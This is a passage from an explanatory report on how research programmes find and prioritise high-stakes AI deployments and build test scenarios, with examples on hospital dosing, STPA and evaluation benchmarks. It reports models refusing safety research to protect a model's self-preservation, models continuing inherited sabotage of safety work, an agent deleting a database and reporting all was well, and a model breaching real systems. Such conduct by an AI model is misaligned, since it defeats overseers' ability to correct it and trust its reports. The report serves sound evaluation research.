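A researcher could find this deployment by first searching the public inventory for every use that involves medical treatment, whether or not it is labelled high-impact. For each use, they would then look for published software that connects agents to the same kind of record system and check whether it can change the records. Here, they would find that a tool for summarising records may also be able to alter them.

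The researcher could then ask the AI provider how many times agents used this function last month and how often a person approved the change first. This is a much narrower question than the one in Anthropic's study, and the provider could answer it by searching all its traffic for the function instead of relying on a random sample to include it. Even a rough answer, such as "between 100 and 1,000 times, mostly without approval", would justify further work.

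The text classifier would help least in this search, because the staff's requests sound ordinary. But the provider could run it on the conversations in which the agent changed a list, and have people read those with the lowest scores as well as the highest. If a conversation changed someone's medicines but scored low, the classifier may have missed the stakes because of the ordinary wording. The readers could then look for failures like the deletions recorded in the incident database, such as an agent removing something it should have kept and reporting that all is well.

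Matching the records would take a lot of work. The sources have no common name or number for a deployment, and FedScoop reports that some agencies don't keep the required identifiers for their own entries. Researchers would have to match entries by what the system does, which software it connects to and what it can change. They would also need a provider willing to answer, and safeguards for patients' privacy. A sensible first trial would cover one kind of record system in a few hospitals.

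Agreement between sources can also be misleading. Stein and Anthropic both found that software development dominates the use of agents, but programmers are especially likely to download tools and to use Anthropic's models. Both studies also used versions of Claude to classify their data. If Claude tends to underrate some kind of medical action, the studies could agree because they share the same error.

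The overlap between two sources can give a rough estimate of how many deployments are missing from both. Suppose a search of public records finds 60 high-stakes medical deployments and a search of provider traffic finds 40, with 12 appearing in both. The traffic search therefore found 20% of the deployments in the public records. If it also found 20% of all high-stakes medical deployments, there would be about 200 in total, and about 112 of them would be in neither source. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

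The true number would probably be higher than 200. The calculation assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a deployment more likely to appear in the other, but a large hospital with a well-known system is more likely to appear in both. Other deployments have almost no chance of appearing in either. For example, if a military hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the federal inventory would exclude it and no provider would see its traffic.

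To find a deployment like that, someone has to ask the people who run it. Stein's comparison of monitoring methods rates interviews and surveys as slow and expensive, but best for covering high-stakes uses, because a regulator can require organisations to disclose private information. A useful survey would ask a hospital which records its AI systems can change, and who checks the changes before a patient receives the next dose. Asking whether the hospital has any high-stakes AI would be less useful, because staff who use an agent to tidy up lists of medicines would probably answer no.

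## How research programmes choose which deployments to study

Even a modest search will find more high-stakes deployments than any research programme can study. Each programme therefore needs a selection rule, meaning a stated or unstated principle for choosing among them. It might prioritise deployments with the worst plausible outcomes, those that have already caused recorded harm, those in the sectors a society depends on most, or those where research would change the most. Programmes tend to mix these rules, and outsiders often can't tell which one decided a particular choice.

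### The worst plausible outcome

A researcher who follows the worst-outcome rule compares the most serious failure each deployment could have, and starts with the deployment whose failure would be worst. The rule assumes that some losses are too large to learn from afterwards, and that researchers can tell a plausible disaster from a merely imaginable one.

It is much harder to judge whether a deployment could plausibly cause a catastrophe than to agree that an outcome, such as a national blackout, would be one. A long enough chain of events can connect almost any deployment to a catastrophe. For example, an AI calendar could double-book an engineer, who misses an inspection of a dam, which then bursts. If five events must follow the double booking, each with a 1 in 10 chance given those before it, the chance that the double booking leads to the dam bursting is 1 in 100,000. A vivid account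 of the sequence can make it seem much more likely.

There has been little concrete material on loss of control to apply the rule to. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios that explained in detail how AI could cause some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough for the researchers to estimate the cost of the outcome, either from a published estimate for a similar disaster or from their own rough calculation.

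They plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity, which they define to include the number of people affected, against persistence, or how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Both axes use the same economic estimate because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph can't show a harm that is severe but easy to stop.

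The scale is also logarithmic, so large differences in cost produce small differences in score. A loss of $1.4 billion, the threshold for a national-level event, scores 62 out of 100, even though the top of the scale, $550 trillion, is about 390,000 times as much. The $140 million award in the American insulin case would score 55.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. Two scenarios end in disruption of critical infrastructure and one in a large war, so they give weak support to a list of high-stakes contexts that starts with infrastructure and the military.

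The researchers sorted the scenarios by how they end, because most had several tangled causes. But someone choosing a deployment to study needs to know where the failure starts, and a scenario that ends in war may not begin with a military system. The list may still be right, since there are other good reasons to worry about power grids and weapons.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a stricter version of the worst-outcome rule, with conditions that limit which imagined outcomes count. It selects model capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than particular deployments. A capability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures for each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

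| Criterion | What the risk must involve |
|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly remedy |

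OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three capabilities that meet all its criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others, including the ability to replicate without human help and the ability to undermine safeguards, are "research categories", which OpenAI studies because they might cause severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria. It handles persuasion separately, by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

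These criteria date from April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds to Astra, a model it was preparing to release, though it had already announced a rewrite of the framework.

The hospital's dosing model would fail the severity test unless a single fault could injure thousands of patients. It would probably also fail the "net new" test, because a typist's mistake had already led to a fatal dose without AI. The "net new" test makes sense for a company that wants to know what dangers its models add, but it would be a poor test for a hospital, because the fact that a person could have made the same mistake doesn't make the patient any safer.

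In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection to the requirement that a risk be measurable. He says the framework covers only specific, named dangers. A danger that nobody has described, or that nobody knows how to test for, can't become a tracked category, however bad it might be.

The research categories partly answer this, because OpenAI can use them to work on a threat before it has a good test for it. But someone still has to name the threat. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework.

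The threshold for severity also depends on whether a company is applying its own criteria or complying with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That financial threshold is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's own criteria. The framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, although manipulation had not become a tracked category under OpenAI's own criteria.

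### Harms already recorded

Researchers can avoid arguing about whether a failure is plausible by studying failures that have happened. Robodebt ruined people, so researchers don't need to show that an automated debt scheme could. Researchers who follow this recorded-harm rule assume that the causes of past failures are still present and that the records are a fair guide to where harm occurs.

A company may fix the cause of an accident before researchers finish studying it. After an agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Replit said it would separate development databases from live ones. A researcher who spent the next year reproducing the accident on Replit might be studying a fault that the company had already fixed. The same deletion could still be possible on dozens of other platforms, so it is more useful to ask where else an agent can delete a live database.

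The bigger weakness is that what gets recorded depends on where people have looked. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Before those two announcements, the public record included neither company's incidents. One disclosure can prompt others, so a sudden cluster of reports may reflect increased searching more than a rise in failures.

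The second Singapore Consensus covers both recorded harms and feared ones. Its contributors arranged the priorities for policymakers mostly by type of risk: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. The list includes sexual abuse images and suicides among vulnerable users because they have happened, and a major biological attack using AI because the contributors think it may become possible within months or years.

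Sorting by type of risk identifies problems that occur across sectors. A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions while giving medical advice or helping with homework. But sorting this way leaves open which deployment to study. One priority in the Consensus is defending agents against hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a document or web page. A researcher could study this defence in a florist's ordering agent or in an agent that edits patients' lists of medicines, and the Consensus does not favour either.

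Contributors from 13 countries commented on drafts of the list, and the final version records what they broadly agreed on. It is therefore a good guide to problems many experts take seriously, but it might omit a danger that only a few of them understood. The contributors also limited the scope to general-purpose AI, so the list would not cover a narrow scoring model like the one in the Dutch benefits affair.

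### Critical sectors

A funder who starts from critical sectors assumes that a deployment's sector is a good enough guide to its stakes, and that a finding about one use will help with related uses. The funder also expects that someone, such as a medical regulator, can act on the results. But a programme that reserved a third of its money for healthcare could spend that whole share on low-stakes tools, such as ones that recommend acne cream.

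Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants show a better way to use sectors. When the AI Security Institute opened the programme, it gave education, healthcare and finance as examples of sectors where it wanted to know what risks advanced AI could bring. It expected AI adoption to increase significantly over the next two to five years, and hoped to find ways to address critical risks before they caused severe harm. It also invited proposals on subjects not tied to one sector, such as misinformation and infrastructure for AI agents.

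The AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications in three stages, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the proposals on merit and potential impact. The institute made the final choice, and each project could receive up to £200,000.

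The sectors named in advance served as suggestions rather than quotas. One project title refers to clinical language models and another to investment strategies. None mentions education, although the institute lists it among the areas the projects cover. Other projects concern judges, telecom networks, wearable devices and agents that play games. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has a project on AI in high-hazard environments.

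This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with choosing by sector, because applicants who know a hospital or a chemical plant can say which use worries them. But the institute could fund only what somebody proposed. If no researcher had access to a grid operator, the reviewers would have seen no project on grid control, however high the stakes.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the stakes influenced the selection. The institute published the titles of the 20 chosen projects and its general criteria, but no scores and no reasons for preferring these projects to the other 62 on the shortlist. The programme also aimed to build a wider research community, which is a good reason to fund a promising newcomer over a project studying a more dangerous deployment.

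### Where research would change most

The remaining rule is to compare what would happen with a study and without it. The most important considerations are neglect (how little work others are doing on the problem) and tractability (how likely a new study is to make progress). A severe danger that fifty teams are investigating may be a worse choice than a moderate one that nobody has examined.

Britain's AI Security Institute uses part of this rule in its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money and to show a clear path from the research to a practical effect.

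The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images of children as comparatively mature, and identifies the main obstacles as a lack of common standards and a lack of willingness among companies to adopt the methods. The harm is severe and widespread, but if companies do not use the existing filters, finding out why may protect more children than developing a slightly better filter.

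This most-difference rule is the obvious choice in principle, since it already includes the stakes. In practice, it depends on guessing what would happen without the study. Applicants make that guess, and they know that admitting someone else would do the work anyway would weaken their request for £200,000. The rule can also favour well-defined problems, because a team can promise with some confidence to measure how often a model misreads a dose, but not to discover how a grid of interacting agents might fail.

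A funder can check a claim that a deployment is neglected by searching for similar studies and asking the people who would have done them. Claims about how much progress a study will make are harder to check in advance, but the funder could compare earlier applicants' promises with what they achieved and discount new promises accordingly.

### Three deployments and four rules

Suppose a programme can fund one study and has three candidates: the hospital's dosing assistant, an AI agent that controls voltage on a national grid, and a tool that selects benefit claims for investigation. A panel scores each from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented. The first row combines severity with exposure because a blackout affects millions of people but kills few of them.

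| | Dosing assistant | Grid-control agent | Benefits-triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, with exposure | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Present use | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Neglect | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tractability | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The dosing assistant scores highest on tractability because pharmacists can usually say what the right dose was. The grid agent is hard to study without the operator's help and a realistic simulator. For the benefits tool, researchers would have to follow claimants for months to learn what happened after the tool selected them.

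Under the worst-outcome rule, the panel would choose the grid agent. Under the recorded-harm rule, it would choose the benefits tool, because welfare agencies have already seriously harmed people with similar systems and many still use them. The critical-sector rule doesn't narrow the choice, since healthcare, energy and public services are on nearly every list of critical sectors. If the panel multiplies scores for neglect and tractability to estimate where research would change most, the dosing assistant gets 15, the benefits tool 12 and the grid agent 8.

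Adding all four rows also puts the dosing assistant first, with 16 points against 15 for the benefits tool and 12 for the grid agent. But if one panel member persuades the others that a welfare office will share its records, the benefits tool's tractability score rises from 3 to 4. The benefits tool then ties with the dosing assistant at 16 points in total, and overtakes it by 16 to 15 when neglect is multiplied by tractability.

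When a difference of one point changes the result, the panel can see which fact to check. In this case, a phone call to the welfare office would help more than another hour of scoring. The sensitivity to one point is not a reason to prefer a more complicated formula.

A programme that relies on the total also makes an unstated choice about time. The grid agent loses seven points because it would score low on present use and tractability in any country where operators have barely begun to use such agents. Those scores are weak evidence of whether its stakes will matter in three years. A programme with 20 grants could reasonably spend most of them on systems already in use and keep a few for deployments still being planned. A programme with one grant has to choose between reducing harm this year and preparing for worse harm later.

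### The value of information

Decision theorists define a study's worth more exactly as its value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the result before deciding. A study that could not change any decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose pharmacists check every dose a hospital's AI model proposes. Dropping the check would free them for other work that would prevent four serious injuries a year. But there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cause 60 serious injuries a year without the check. On average, dropping the check would cause six serious injuries a year and prevent four, so the hospital should keep it.

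Suppose a study could establish for certain whether the flaw exists. There is a 90% chance that it would rule the flaw out, in which case the hospital could drop the check and prevent four injuries a year. Otherwise, the hospital would keep the check and be no worse off. The study would therefore prevent an average of 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, injuries a year.

| Situation | Best choice without a study | Value of the study, in injuries prevented a year |
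|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a flaw, and the study would always find it | Keep the check | 3.6 |
| 10% chance of a flaw, and the study would miss it half the time | Keep the check | 0.8 |
| 1% chance of a flaw, and the study would always find it | Drop the check | 0.6 |
| The law requires the check | Keep the check | 0 |

A study that misses half of all flaws loses more than half its value, because the hospital would sometimes drop the check after the study wrongly found no flaw. In the second row, the study has a 95% chance of giving a clean result, which prevents an average of 3.8 injuries a year. But it also has a 5% chance of giving a result that is clean and wrong, which causes an average of three injuries a year.

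The last row has the same model, patients and possible flaw as the first. The study is worth nothing to the hospital only because the law already determines what the hospital will do. It might still be worth a great deal to a legislator considering repeal of that law.

For the same reason, a study of grid-control agents is most useful shortly before an operator decides whether to buy one. A project supported by the Challenge Fund could take about eight months from first application to start date if each stage used its full time. A researcher who waits for the operator to announce a purchase may therefore deliver results a year after the contract is signed.

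Under this method, studying a product appears to have no value if the company announces that it will release the product whatever researchers find. A company could therefore avoid scrutiny by refusing to change its plans. To prevent this, research programmes should count everyone who could act on the result, including regulators, insurers, customers and courts.

Good information can also fail to change a decision when it should. Australian officials received internal legal advice in 2014 that the averaging behind Robodebt did not fit the law, and the scheme went ahead anyway. A programme that wants its work to influence decisions should ask who has promised to read the result and what they would do differently. But it should keep some money for open-ended research, because nobody can list the decisions that depend on an undiscovered danger.

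### Acting early or waiting for harm

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem of when to act on a risk an "evidence dilemma". Governments or companies that act before the evidence is strong may waste effort on a danger that never appears, but if they wait, people may get hurt in the meantime. In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology in general. Society can change a technology easily when it is new and its effects are unknown, but by the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed easily.

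OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In a note to its framework, it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but recognises that new kinds of severe risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how difficult that is to apply. Before the Hugging Face breach, the company mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation for models above a certain level of capability. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. That is a fair reason for having been selective earlier, but using so much computing for monitoring is much easier to justify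 after an incident.

The dilemma is less severe for choosing what to study than for deciding what to ban. If a government wrongly bans AI scribes, every clinic in the country loses the time the scribes save, whereas a funder that wrongly spends £200,000 studying them loses money it could have spent on something else. Researchers can therefore choose a deployment on evidence that would be much too weak to justify a law.

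Funding speculative work still means turning down other projects, since about 14 in every 15 applicants for the British grants got nothing. A programme can limit this loss by funding speculative work in steps. For example, it could pay an engineer for a month to find out whether grid operators plan to let agents control voltage. If none does, the programme has lost only a month's pay, but if several do, it can fund a simulator before any of them starts.

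### The pull of accessible data

Researchers often study the deployments they can access, even when they would prefer to study others. Anyone can buy access to a popular chatbot and run 10,000 questions through it in an afternoon. Studying a bank's payment agent requires a contract, a security review and a manager willing to risk embarrassment. Usage data have the same bias, because they come mainly from companies that choose to publish them.

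The review of loss-of-control scenarios is also limited by what can be measured. Stix and colleagues needed a common measure and used money, the most practical one available. This excluded 28 of the 40 scenarios from the graph and made it easier to include those that end in extinction. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar effect, although its research categories reduce this effect.

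When access is poor, researchers can also test an everyday task that resembles a serious one. NIST, the American standards agency, did this in the pilot of ARIA, the programme it launched in 2024 to assess the risks and impacts of AI. The pilot's three tasks were discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular diets, and recommending places to travel.

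Each task involves a failure that also matters in other settings. A chatbot that reveals how a series ends has disclosed information it was supposed to withhold, as a hospital assistant would if it told a visitor a patient's diagnosis. Stand-in tasks are useful because ordinary people can take part without special training, several companies can submit comparable systems, and a failure does no more harm than spoiling a story.

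The low stakes also limit what the results can show. People may try much harder to extract a celebrity's medical record than the ending of a television series. A nurse may check a dose more carefully than a traveller checks a museum's opening hours, or less carefully at the end of a long shift. A good score on the stand-in is therefore weak evidence that the hospital assistant is safe. A bad score is more informative, because a system that reveals a plot twist it was meant to withhold probably should not have access to medical records.

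Researchers can show how convenient data influenced their choice by naming the deployment they would have studied if access were no obstacle. A team might write that it wanted to test a bank's live payment agent but will test a public shopping agent instead. A funder could then judge whether the two agents are similar enough, or whether the money would be better spent on persuading the bank to grant access.

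### Who should choose

Which deployments get studied depends on who chooses as well as on the rule they use. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews explanations of how each tracked risk could lead to harm. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The British grants involved many more outsiders, although the institute still made the final decisions.

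People inside a company know things about its models that nobody else does. They also have a reason, not necessarily a conscious one, to prefer studying risks that the company can measure and fix without delaying a product. A reasonable compromise is to let developers give evidence about their own systems but not vote on whether to study them.

People affected by a system should have a vote on which deployments to study, because they often know where the harm happens. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an engineer might have studied whether the model's scores were accurate, but a parent could have explained that the repayment demands that followed were what ruined families, which would have led to a study of those demands instead.

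British medical research offers a precedent. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. Although patients do not design the trials, they help decide what a trial should find out, and a panel on AI deployments has to make a similar choice.

Giving affected people a vote raises reasonable doubts. One benefit claimant can't speak for all claimants, and someone badly hurt by a system may understandably want the whole budget spent on studying it. Affected people may also be unable to judge whether a simulator would work. The same is true of most experts outside their own field, and an engineer who has spent ten years on power grids may be just as attached to studying grids. It helps to appoint at least two affected people, pay them the same as other members, and have everyone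 score the candidate deployments privately before the discussion starts.

This works less well for rare disasters. A failure of the grid agent would affect everyone who uses electricity, but nobody has lived through one. The panel could instead invite people who have lived through something similar, such as a hospital manager who kept a ward running during the Spanish blackout.

### What a selection record should contain

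A programme can defend its choice only if others can see how it chose. The record can be short, and for the dosing assistant it could fit on a page.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | The dosing assistant, the grid-control agent and the benefits-triage tool, with the reasons for rejecting two of them |
| Rule | Study the case where research would change most, among deployments that could kill or ruin someone; agreed before scoring |
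| Failure of concern | A doctor accepts a dangerously wrong dose at a glance |
| Evidence | A typing error of this kind has killed a patient; nobody knows how often the model makes one |
| Scores | Each member's scores, and a note that one extra point for the benefits tool would change the winner |
| Decision at issue | Whether the hospital drops the pharmacist's check; the chief pharmacist decides in June |
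| Access | The team will use a training system because the hospital will not allow tests on live orders |
| Interests | One member advises the company that sells the model and did not vote |
| Review | The panel will reconsider if a grid operator gives an agent direct control of voltage |

The list of rejected deployments may be the most useful part of a programme's selection record for other researchers. If five programmes independently reject grid control because they can't get a simulator, a funder who reads their records could build one for all of them. Without those records, each programme would know only about its own decision, and people might assume that grid control hasn't been studied because it isn't dangerous.

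Some details should stay private. Revealing that a particular grid has no independent shutdown could help an attacker, and a hospital may agree to a study only if it stays anonymous. The programme can withhold those facts and still publish its selection rule, the kinds of deployment it considered and the date of its next review.

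## Turning a chosen deployment into a scenario that can be tested

A programme that has decided to study the hospital's dosing assistant still needs a scenario to test. The description "a model proposes doses and a doctor accepts or changes them" covers thousands of possible events, most of them harmless. A scenario describes one event in enough detail that two teams working separately would run the same test.

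### The parts of a scenario

Suppose the team starts with the tenfold insulin error from the American malpractice case. The team first has to describe the system and what it is permitted to do. If the assistant can only display a dose, the test covers its advice, but if it can also write orders into the pharmacy system, the test has to cover orders that no doctor has read.

The team then specifies the people and the task. It has to say who reads the AI's suggestion, how long they have and what else they are doing, because a specialist with one patient and a junior doctor with twenty may treat the same suggestion very differently. The task might be to set tonight's insulin for a particular patient, using that patient's record.

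The failure is that the assistant proposes 80 units instead of 8. The team can wait for the assistant to make this mistake, which tests the model, or plant the mistake, which tests the people who are supposed to catch the assistant's errors.

The team then writes out the path to harm and marks each point where someone or something could catch the error. Here, the doctor approves the dose, the pharmacy supplies it, a nurse injects it and the patient's blood sugar collapses. This step can rule out a scenario before anyone runs it. If the pharmacy's software blocks any dose above 50 units, the error stops there and the team needs to choose a different failure to test.

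Finally, the team chooses an outcome to measure. It can't count deaths in a simulation, so it needs a measure of an earlier step that could lead to them, such as the share of wrong doses that doctors approve.

### Finding failures with STPA

Tests based on a famous accident tend to cover accidents that people already guard against. Safety engineers have methods for finding others. One of the most influential is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA rests on the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken part.

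*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes the four steps of the analysis from the method's handbook. Analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

For the dosing assistant, the loss is a patient's injury or death, and the hazard is a dose that is wrong for the patient's current condition. Control runs from the assistant to the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient. Information, such as blood tests and notes, runs the other way. A control action is anything one of them passes down the chain, such as a proposed dose or an approval, and it can be unsafe in four ways.

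| Type of unsafe action | Example from the dosing assistant |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It proposes no insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is dangerously high |
| Harmful when given | It proposes 80 units for a patient who needs 8 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It proposes a mealtime dose two hours before the meal |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | It keeps proposing the dose a patient needed while taking steroids, after the steroids have stopped |

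The last row is the least obvious. Steroids raise blood sugar, so a diabetic patient often needs more insulin while taking them and less after stopping. Suppose a doctor writes a note stopping the steroid, but nobody updates the medication list until the next day. The assistant can read both but relies on the list, so it proposes 24 units again, although the patient now needs 12. The doctor recognises the dose from yesterday and approves it. The pharmacist's check flags only doses outside the usual range, and 24 units is well within it, so the patient receives the full dose and their blood sugar falls overnight.

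This case is a better scenario than the tenfold error because no equipment has broken and the wrong dose looks normal, so the existing checks would probably miss it.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for AI control. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests.

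The main drawback is the labour, since four controllers and four types of unsafe action give 16 combinations to consider even if each controller has only one action. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* therefore proposes that language models help to draft the unsafe actions and the events that could cause them. That could save a lot of time, but such a tool can introduce faults. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool and identifies hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed with unresolved errors.

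### Typical cases and built ones

STPA gives no probabilities, so the team can't tell from it whether the steroid error would happen every day or once in ten years. The team could test the assistant on a random sample of the hospital's past decisions or on cases built around the error.

Suppose the hospital makes 200 insulin decisions a day, or 73,000 a year. If the assistant proposes no dangerous dose in a random sample of 1,000 of these decisions, its true rate of dangerous proposals is probably below 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 219 dangerous proposals a year.

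Suppose that in 1 decision in 500 the patient has just stopped a steroid, and that the assistant gets 30% of those decisions wrong. The assistant would then make about 44 dangerous proposals a year. The random sample would include only about two such patients and would have a 55% chance of containing no errors of this kind. A set of 200 cases built to include a recently stopped steroid would contain about 60.

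The built cases can't show how often the error happens in the hospital, because the team decided how many to include. The assistant's 30% error rate on those cases is 500 times its error rate across all the hospital's insulin doses. To estimate the number of errors per year, the team needs the hospital's records to find how often patients stop taking steroids, and the built cases to find how often the assistant then gets the dose wrong.

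Built cases are mostly better than random samples for studying severity. A random sample shows how bad ordinary mistakes are, but it will probably contain none of the worst. A built case can show how a rare mistake might kill someone, although its author has chosen part of that severity. For example, making the patient frail and leaving the night nurse with thirty beds will make the outcome worse, but the result is useful only if such nights occur.

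AI companies also combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

### SAFE and the decision to look

Most safety tests give a model the dangerous fact and observe what it does. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) used a benchmark called SAFE to test whether models would look for that fact themselves.

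In each environment, the model plays a professional who has to decide whether to launch an AI system. In the healthcare version, it plays a clinical director deciding whether to launch an emergency triage assistant, and it can read or skip a clinical validation report before the launch. If it reads the report, it sees a finding and chooses whether to halt the launch, proceed or fix part of the problem.

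SAFE covers five domains: healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Tafveez crossed them with three probabilities that the report contains a problem, four levels of severity, five costs of looking and three ways of presenting the evidence. This produced 900 environments, and Tafveez ran each model five times in each one.

| Model | Looked at the evidence | Looked when severity was negligible | Looked when severity was high |
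|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly always |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

These figures come from the environments that offered a named report directly. Severity had a large effect on whether models inspected. Probability had a much smaller effect. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. Inspecting more often also didn't predict more caution afterwards. Opus 4.8 inspected most often but had the lowest rate of halting after seeing a finding, at 53%.

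In a separate experiment with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always looked when looking carried no penalty and created no obligations. With a 60-point penalty for looking, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. A hospital equivalent might be a slow records system that makes an assistant less likely to check a patient's kidney function.

The crossed design is SAFE's main strength. Because one factor changes while the others stay the same, a researcher can tell whether cost itself reduced inspection or the expensive cases differed in some other way. The design also lets researchers measure how much the sector's name matters. Inspection by the same model varied by 10 to 16 points across the five domains, much less than it varied with severity.

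The benchmark's fixed scores are harder to defend. A successful launch always earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150 and a cancelled one earns nothing. If every problem in a report led to a failed launch, reading the report would raise the expected score whenever 150 times the probability of a problem exceeded the points deducted for reading. With a 30-point deduction, a model that maximised its expected score would skip the report at a 10% chance of a problem and read it at 40%. Severity would make no difference, because a failed launch loses 150 points whether the problem was a mislabelled setting or a serious bias.

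The models' strong response to severity could therefore mean that they give weight to harm beyond its effect on the score, or that they treat worse problems as more likely to make a launch fail. SAFE can't separate these explanations. Tafveez acknowledges a further difficulty: the highest severity level changes the type of harm as well as its size. That level describes bias against a protected group, with legal exposure, and doesn't mention a death even in emergency triage.

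SAFE also explicitly gives the model the option to inspect. A real dosing assistant gets no such prompt, so it must notice that something is missing from the record before it can decide to look for it.

### A research assistant inside an AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates long stretches of work in an AI company rather than a single scored decision. The tested model acts as a research assistant and gets a task such as writing training data or summarising experiments. It can do the task properly or sabotage it by quietly doing it badly.

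A second model, the evaluator, simulates the users and the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers built the setup on Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make it more realistic. They then varied four features of the scenario.

| Feature | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Motivation | The research aims to change something the model might want to protect, such as its self-preservation, or something ordinary, such as its mathematics |
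| Activity | The assistant writes training data, summarises experiments or chooses monitors |
| Replacement threat | The research affects the tested model itself or a different one |
| Autonomy | The assistant works alone or with a user |

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm.

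The researchers did find, without looking for it, that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example because they considered a model's self-preservation worth keeping. Most of these refusals stemmed from the motivation behind the research, while the threat of replacement made no difference overall. If the researchers had tested only one version of the scenario, they could have wrongly attributed the refusals to the threat.

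AISI later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused. But AISI also added scenarios built as worst cases, in which the model takes over work that already contains reasoning and actions aimed at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

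The 7% applies only when a model inherits such work, which may never happen, so it is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview sabotages research. It is still useful to a company whose models hand tasks to one another. The absence of sabotage in the 297 scenarios would suggest a rate below about 1% only if they were a random sample of real research tasks, which they are not. A model might also sabotage only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

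### Wording and missing users

Small details in a scenario can change its result. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three AI agents contribute to a shared goal, under rules that could eliminate one of them if the group fell short. With GPT-5.1 agents, the poorest agent was targeted in 22% of games when the rule didn't name the loser and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical. A team's conclusion about these agents would therefore have depended heavily on which wording it tested.

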